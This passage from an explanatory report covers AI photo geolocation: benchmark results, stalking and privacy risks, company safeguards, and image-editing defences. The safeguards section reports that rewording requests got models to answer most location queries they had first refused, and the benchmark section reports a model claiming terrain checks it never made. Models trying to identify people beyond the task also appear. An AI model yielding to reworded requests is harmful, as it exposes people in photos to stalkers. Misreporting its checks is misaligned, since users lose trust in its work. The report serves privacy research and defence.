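Two months later Bellingcat ran the test again with newer models, leaving out five photos it had published in the meantime. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* graded each answer from 0 to 10 by how specific and accurate it was. Google's AI Mode, a version of its search engine that uses Gemini, came first. Bellingcat called OpenAI's new GPT-5 "a considerable downgrade" from o4-mini-high. Given a photo of a street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had named the street, but GPT-5 in Thinking mode chose the wrong country.

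Another photo showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most of the older models recognised the country but picked Scheveningen, a resort down the coast with a Ferris wheel on its pier. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the beach in France. Only AI Mode correctly identified Noordwijk. OpenAI had also removed o4-mini-high from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, so for a time its paying customers had a worse geolocation tool than in the spring. Goedecke's results suggest that this decline lasted into 2026.

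Postma and Ramalho ran a third round of tests in October 2026, using 52 photos that had never appeared online, including harder ones. They asked each model for a single pair of coordinates. They tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), along with two specialised geolocation tools. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models located at least 10 of the 52 photos to within a kilometre, and the top models located more than half to within 25 km.

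Ten out of 52 is 19 per cent, close to what Anthropic measured for its stronger models on a hundred times as many photos. The two tests used different pictures and methods, so their rough agreement makes both more believable. The earlier Bellingcat rounds are harder to compare with the third because the scoring changed and the photos became more difficult. Postma and Ramalho still judged that the models had improved markedly, but they concluded that none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot and that people remain necessary for work others have to trust.

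### Ten photos with web search

The most recent test is 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). Fact-checkers at the Chinese news site, known in English as The Paper, collected ten photos from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, and removed the coordinates. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six of the photos within a kilometre. The median error was 259 km for the free version of Gemini, running Gemini 3, and 420 km for the Chinese model DeepSeek.

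ChatGPT could search the web, which helped it work out where one photo of a shore in southern Chile was taken. It identified a pier in the photo, then found a 2023 Chilean government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form in many parts of the world when moist wind crosses mountains.

The fact-checkers warn that ten photos, each tried once, can give random results. ChatGPT placed six of the ten within a kilometre, which would not be surprising if its true success rate were anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. A single guess can also change the median a lot, because the median for ten photos is halfway between the fifth-best and sixth-best guesses. Gemini's median was 259 km. Five of its guesses were within 25 km, so its sixth-best must have been about 500 km off. If that guess had also been within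 25 km, the median would have been at city level.

The same test also shows that GeoGuessr points can be misleading. When the fact-checkers ranked the tools by points, GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, came first and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao came second. Both were less precise than ChatGPT on most photos, but the formula rewards consistency across different kinds of scene, and they were more consistent.

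Before the test, the fact-checkers ranked the photos by how hard they looked. They ranked as easiest a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a landmark and a legible bus-stop sign. It came only seventh in the six tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The only photo that every tool placed within a kilometre was one from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked in the middle. People's own ability to place a photo is therefore a poor guide to whether they should post it.

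Progress has been uneven. Google led in August 2025, yet its free chatbot was far behind OpenAI's in this small test. Its newest model was among the best in Bellingcat's test. OpenAI's models got worse after o3 and appear to have recovered with GPT-6. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. A model's release date or general reputation is a weak guide to how well it will locate a photo.

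The Paper's fact-checkers observed that once a model has chosen the wrong place, further searching tends to turn up material that supports that choice. Models may also claim checks they never made. After the test, ChatGPT acknowledged that it hadn't matched the terrain in Google Earth.

Eliot Higgins had expected people to keep checking the models' answers. Willison (2025) quoted him comparing the new models to an electric whisk replacing a hand whisk. It does the same job faster, but "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff" at the end.

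## How serious is the privacy risk, and what reduces it?

Willison warned that any photo a person shares "could be used to identify your location". The danger depends heavily on whether that location is a region, a neighbourhood or an address. Good models can now identify the region for most outdoor photos and the neighbourhood for a sizeable minority. They seldom find the address from one photo, although several photos or a few facts about the person make this more likely.

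### Region, neighbourhood or address

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 525 outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and pictures that gave the location away directly. Each model had to list the visual clues and then narrow the location from country to street, using web search to check its guesses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got within 200 km of the true location for 79 per cent of the photos and within a kilometre for 26 per cent. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini were 67 and 17 per cent.

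Gemini's reasoning suggests why regions are so much easier to identify. When it placed a photo within a kilometre, it cited signs most often, in 69 per cent of cases. When it placed a photo only roughly, it relied mostly on landscape, plants and climate. The clues a model lists aren't always the ones it used, but the pattern is plausible, because hills and poppies can be enough to identify a coast, while finding the street usually takes a small, local detail.

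*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on addresses. It tested whether models could name the right street or block, which is less precise than a house number. On 172 photos made to resemble social media posts, o3 and GPT-5 each did so about 13 per cent of the time. On 600 street scenes from 60 cities, o3 did so only 3 per cent of the time. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast across 25 models, with 61 per cent accuracy on images like those on social media and poor results on generic street views. The pictures people post may therefore be easier to place than ordinary street scenes.

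How much each outcome matters depends on what the searcher already knows. If someone has moved across the country to escape a violent partner, revealing the region alone may put them in danger. A former colleague who already knows a person's city learns nothing from the region, but could learn a lot from the neighbourhood.

### Photos of people and their homes

A photo's location may be a person's home or just somewhere they once had coffee. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, built their test around this difference. They took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California and sorted most of them into three levels of risk:

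- Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from home, and can reveal where that person was at one moment.
- Level 2 photos show a home or the private space around it, such as a fenced backyard, with no identifiable person as the subject. The risk lasts as long as the household lives there.
- Level 3 photos show an identifiable person at home, and carry both risks.

The researchers gave the photos to 13 models and to 268 people recruited online, who could search the web but had little geolocation experience. The researchers counted a guess as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres) of the true location, because California's privacy law uses that radius to define "precise geolocation".

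| Who guessed | Gave a usable address | Median error | Precise with one guess | Precise with three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, open-weight | 89% | 30.9 km | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 7.1% |

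GPT-4o's median error looks so good because the medians cover only the photos for which a model gave an address. GPT-4o gave one for about one photo in eight, probably the easy ones. The precise shares cover all the photos, so they make a fairer comparison. By that measure, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 2.5 to just over 3 times as well as the people.

They still missed about four photos in five, and even a precise guess leaves about a square kilometre to search. The photos with the most at stake were also the hardest to place. The share of precise guesses fell by about 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2, and by almost 3 more at Level 3.

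The test may overstate the risk from an average post. The researchers deliberately included house numbers and licence plates in their scenes, and they worked in a state where models do especially well.

General-purpose models have had difficulty locating indoor photos, but developers are working on these too. *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues* (Cawley, October 2026) describes a tool for photos taken inside homes. Cawley reported that even the height of the towels could help identify a home, and asked whether police might use the technology.

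### How more photos and other facts help

Suppose someone posts ten photos from their neighbourhood, and a model has a one-in-four chance of placing each within a kilometre. If those chances were independent, the model would place at least one photo within a kilometre 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The real figure would be lower because photos of the same streets show the same plants and houses, so a model that fails on one will often fail on the next. Anyone using the model to find the person also has to know which guess to believe. But wrong guesses tend to scatter, so if the model places three photos in the same suburb, that suburb is a good place to start looking.

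Written posts can also help locate someone. Anthropic gave six models a week of public tweets from each of 1,697 people, with the usernames removed, and asked where each person lived. At least one model got within a kilometre of the likely home for 135 of them, or 8 per cent. Most of those 135 had mentioned something specific, such as a student hall, a named venue or a street. Another 17 had left clues such as slang, local sports teams or transit lines. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck.

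The models also tried to identify people, although the task was only to locate them. One user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname. Two models searched surname or genealogy records and found the family's metropolitan area, but their final guesses were about 90 km from the user's home. Anthropic had restricted the searches, and thinks models with unrestricted web access and several rounds of research would do better.

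Luo and colleagues assumed that the searcher knew nothing about the person in the photo, but stalkers often know a name, a workplace or a former address. Even if a model can only narrow a photo's location to three cities, that may be enough for someone who knows that the person's sister lives in one of them.

### Could people always do this?

Many readers were unimpressed in April 2025. Under Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* (2025), one commenter wrote that the ability was "nothing new", since Google's image search was already good at recognising distinctive places. Another said that anyone who had dabbled in open-source investigation knew plenty of tools that could do the same. This commenter thought people should still follow the old advice to avoid posting revealing information and to use their privacy settings to keep strangers out.

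The best-known stalking case dates from 2019, years before o3. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a man worked out where a Japanese pop idol lived from selfies she had posted, and assaulted her. Luo and colleagues, who name her as Ena Matsuoka, included photos of reflections in their test because the stalker had studied the reflections in her eyes. Researchers still cite this case in 2026, which suggests that well-documented attacks using the new models are scarce.

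Anthropic accepts that the information was often already available, but argues that what protected people "is not secrecy so much as cost". Plenty of data that could identify or locate someone is free online or cheap to buy, but searching and connecting it took skilled analysts many hours. If a model does that work, individuals and small groups can attempt searches that were previously beyond them. Governments and other large organisations can also go through data they have held for years but lacked the staff to study.

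In one of Anthropic's own tests, models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, using invented posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Shi and colleagues' method for processing photos cost less than 20 cents a picture, including web searches, or under $200 for a thousand.

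The argument from cost is strongest for searches that cover many people, because nobody would have paid analysts to locate every person in a large set of selfies. It is weaker for an obsessed stalker, who may be willing to spend every evening for a month on one victim. Such a stalker benefits more from the added skill than from the time saved, and Luo and colleagues' comparison with non-experts suggests that the gain in skill is considerable.

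Guesses are easy to get, but someone still has to check them. Gemini 3 Flash was more than a kilometre off for about three photos in four, and a searcher who doesn't know which guesses are close has to compare them with Street View. Models can help with that, so checking will probably get easier too.

The other half of the objection is that people who post photos publicly have given up their privacy. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, answer it with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Someone who posts a selfie to show off a haircut hasn't agreed to publish the address of the house in the background. Bystanders in the picture may not have agreed to share anything.

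Yang and colleagues tested whether models follow such norms. Human annotators looked at 1,200 real photos and decided whether a model should give the exact location, give only the city or country, or decline. A tourist posing at a Las Vegas landmark presumably doesn't mind being located, but a protester might. Asked directly where the photos were taken, GPT-5 gave more detail than the annotators thought it should in 47.6 per cent of cases. o3 agreed with the annotators most often, at 49.7 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. The researchers had picked photos with sensitive content, so the models would probably do better on an ordinary mix.

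### Who is exposed, and who is accountable?

*Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report from the campaign group Privacy International's project with three universities, notes that most people don't know widely available AI tools can work out where their photos were taken. It lists covert surveillance, doxxing, discriminatory policing and profiling among the immediate risks. It also covers threats aimed at women, surveillance by authoritarian governments, and companies that might profit from locations inferred from users' pictures. People may stop attending demonstrations for fear that a photo will show they were there, so the harm can reach people nobody has tried to find.

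This lists possible harms but doesn't show how common each one is. It does extend Willison's warning beyond the people he addressed, who have a reason to worry about their safety. A protester may have no such reason until after a change of government, when their photos are already online.

Privacy International found gaps in the legal and regulatory oversight of vision-language models. Outsiders can't easily tell how a closed commercial system works out a location, which makes it harder to assess the risk or show what went wrong. The group wants regulators to assess and reduce these risks consistently.

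### What companies do

When the trend took off in April 2025, OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and would act when it saw people abusing its products, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware added that inventive users might get around the safeguards for a time.

Refusals reduce the risk somewhat. In Luo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4 models gave a usable address for fewer than a quarter of the photos when allowed one guess. But rewording the request got Claude Opus 4 to answer 94 per cent of the questions it had left unanswered, and GPT-4o to answer 74 per cent. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University, whose tests included newer models, report that rewording could raise the response rate to 100 per cent.

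Opus 4 then gave a precise location for only about 4 per cent of the questions it had first left unanswered, compared with almost 12 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of the missing answers may therefore have reflected an inability to place the photo as well as caution.

A stricter ban would also block legitimate uses, because the model can't determine whether the person asking took the photo, found it in a family album or copied it from an ex-partner's account. Refusing everyone would stop journalists from verifying war photos and Willison from testing his own snapshot. Yang and colleagues want models to decide how much to disclose based on the picture, which would allow more legitimate uses, but their results show that models were far from doing this well.

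Anthropic has also added classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of misuse. The summary of its September 2026 study presents them as a response to both surveillance and weapons work, but the fuller description mentions only weapons development requests. It is therefore unclear whether asking Claude where a stranger's photo was taken would trigger them. Anthropic expects the classifiers to be imperfect because the same skills have harmless uses.

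None of these safeguards works well for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close the user's account. Once people have downloaded a model, they can run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't take it back. In Luo and colleagues' test, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick was only slightly better than the non-experts. The newer Kimi K3, however, comes close to Anthropic's Opus 5 at placing photos within a kilometre. Anthropic competes with the makers of these models, so it has an interest in stressing their dangers, but its measurements support the concern. Safeguards on commercial services may still deter casual users, who are unlikely to set up a large model themselves.

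### What users can do

Removing EXIF metadata is still worth doing, but it leaves the visual clues, and the photo tests in this section relied on those alone.

Covering up an obvious clue helps only slightly. Xu and colleagues had o3 choose the most revealing small detail in each photo, then masked it. The share of photos that o3 placed in the right city fell from 29 to 25 per cent. In one example, they removed a Tiffany & Co. shopfront and the model still answered Columbus, Ohio, using other clues. When they added a plaque to the Cuban writer José Martí instead, the model changed its guess to Coral Gables, Florida.

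The new defences therefore try to mislead the model. Shi and colleagues' GeoShift picks a false location with a similar landscape and climate, then has an image editor change a few small details to match it. For a photo of a sailing ship in San Diego, it renamed the ship, replaced the American flag with an Australian one and added a faint watermark reading "Sydney". Xu and colleagues' GeoCloak makes three versions of a photo by removing, replacing or adding one detail, and keeps the version that moves o3's guess furthest.

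*Hiding in Plain Sight* uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates images, to make subtle changes throughout the picture while leaving signs and flags in place. A program trained to link images with GPS coordinates guides those changes towards a wrong location. The table compares the three defences on Google's models.

| Defence | Model and photos | Close guesses, before and after | Rougher guesses, before and after |
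|---|---|---|---|
| GeoShift | Gemini 3 Flash, 525 worldwide photos | Within 1 km: 25.7% to 3.8% | Within 25 km: 58.5% to 12.0% |
| GeoCloak | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 172 Californian photos | Right street or block: 12.1% to 3.0% | Right city: 44.6% to 11.8% |
| Diffusion-based method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Level 3 photos from *Doxing via the Lens* | Within 1 km: 18.2% to 3.0% | Within 25 km: 61.1% to 46.4% |

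All three methods greatly reduced the number of close guesses. The diffusion-based method did much less to hide the city, and Gemini still came within 200 km for 86 per cent of the protected photos. That protection may be enough for someone who only wants to hide their street, but not for someone hiding from a person who doesn't know which state they live in.

The better protection makes the picture less truthful. Friends looking at the San Diego photo would see an Australian flag too. GeoCloak's edits are smaller, but 20 volunteers judged only 85 per cent of its pictures natural, compared with 98 per cent of the originals. Three assessors gave the diffusion-based method more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness.

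Ordinary users would also find the tools awkward. GeoCloak needs five or six queries to o3 and three rounds of editing, each taking about 25 seconds on an expensive data-centre processor. GeoShift costs about 6 cents and takes 36 seconds per photo, but the user has to send the original to Google's image editor. The diffusion-based method takes about two minutes on a high-end gaming graphics card. It needs under 3 GB of graphics memory, so a social media site could plausibly run it for its users.

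A searcher who suspects that a photo has been edited can recover some of the lost accuracy by asking for several guesses. When Shi and colleagues allowed Gemini three guesses, at least one came within a kilometre for 9 per cent of the protected photos. They also found that in 65 per cent of the photos GeoShift failed to protect, the model detected that the edited clues didn't fit the rest of the scene and disregarded them. The other unprotected photos contained something too distinctive to disguise with a small edit.

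Newer models may detect more in a photo. Shi and colleagues argue that changing what a picture shows should be more reliable than subtle image-wide changes, which can stop working when models change. Wang and colleagues in effect reply that their changes affect the image's meaning as well as its pixels, and they show protection against five commercial models. Neither group tested its defence on Anthropic's Mythos models.

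Protecting several photos of the same place is still an unsolved problem. If GeoShift makes one picture of a house look like it was taken in Sydney and the next in Cape Town, the contradiction reveals the editing. Shi and colleagues suggest assigning one false location to all the pictures from the same place and making the edits consistent, but they haven't built this yet. It would also have to account for unprotected photos that the person or their friends posted years ago.
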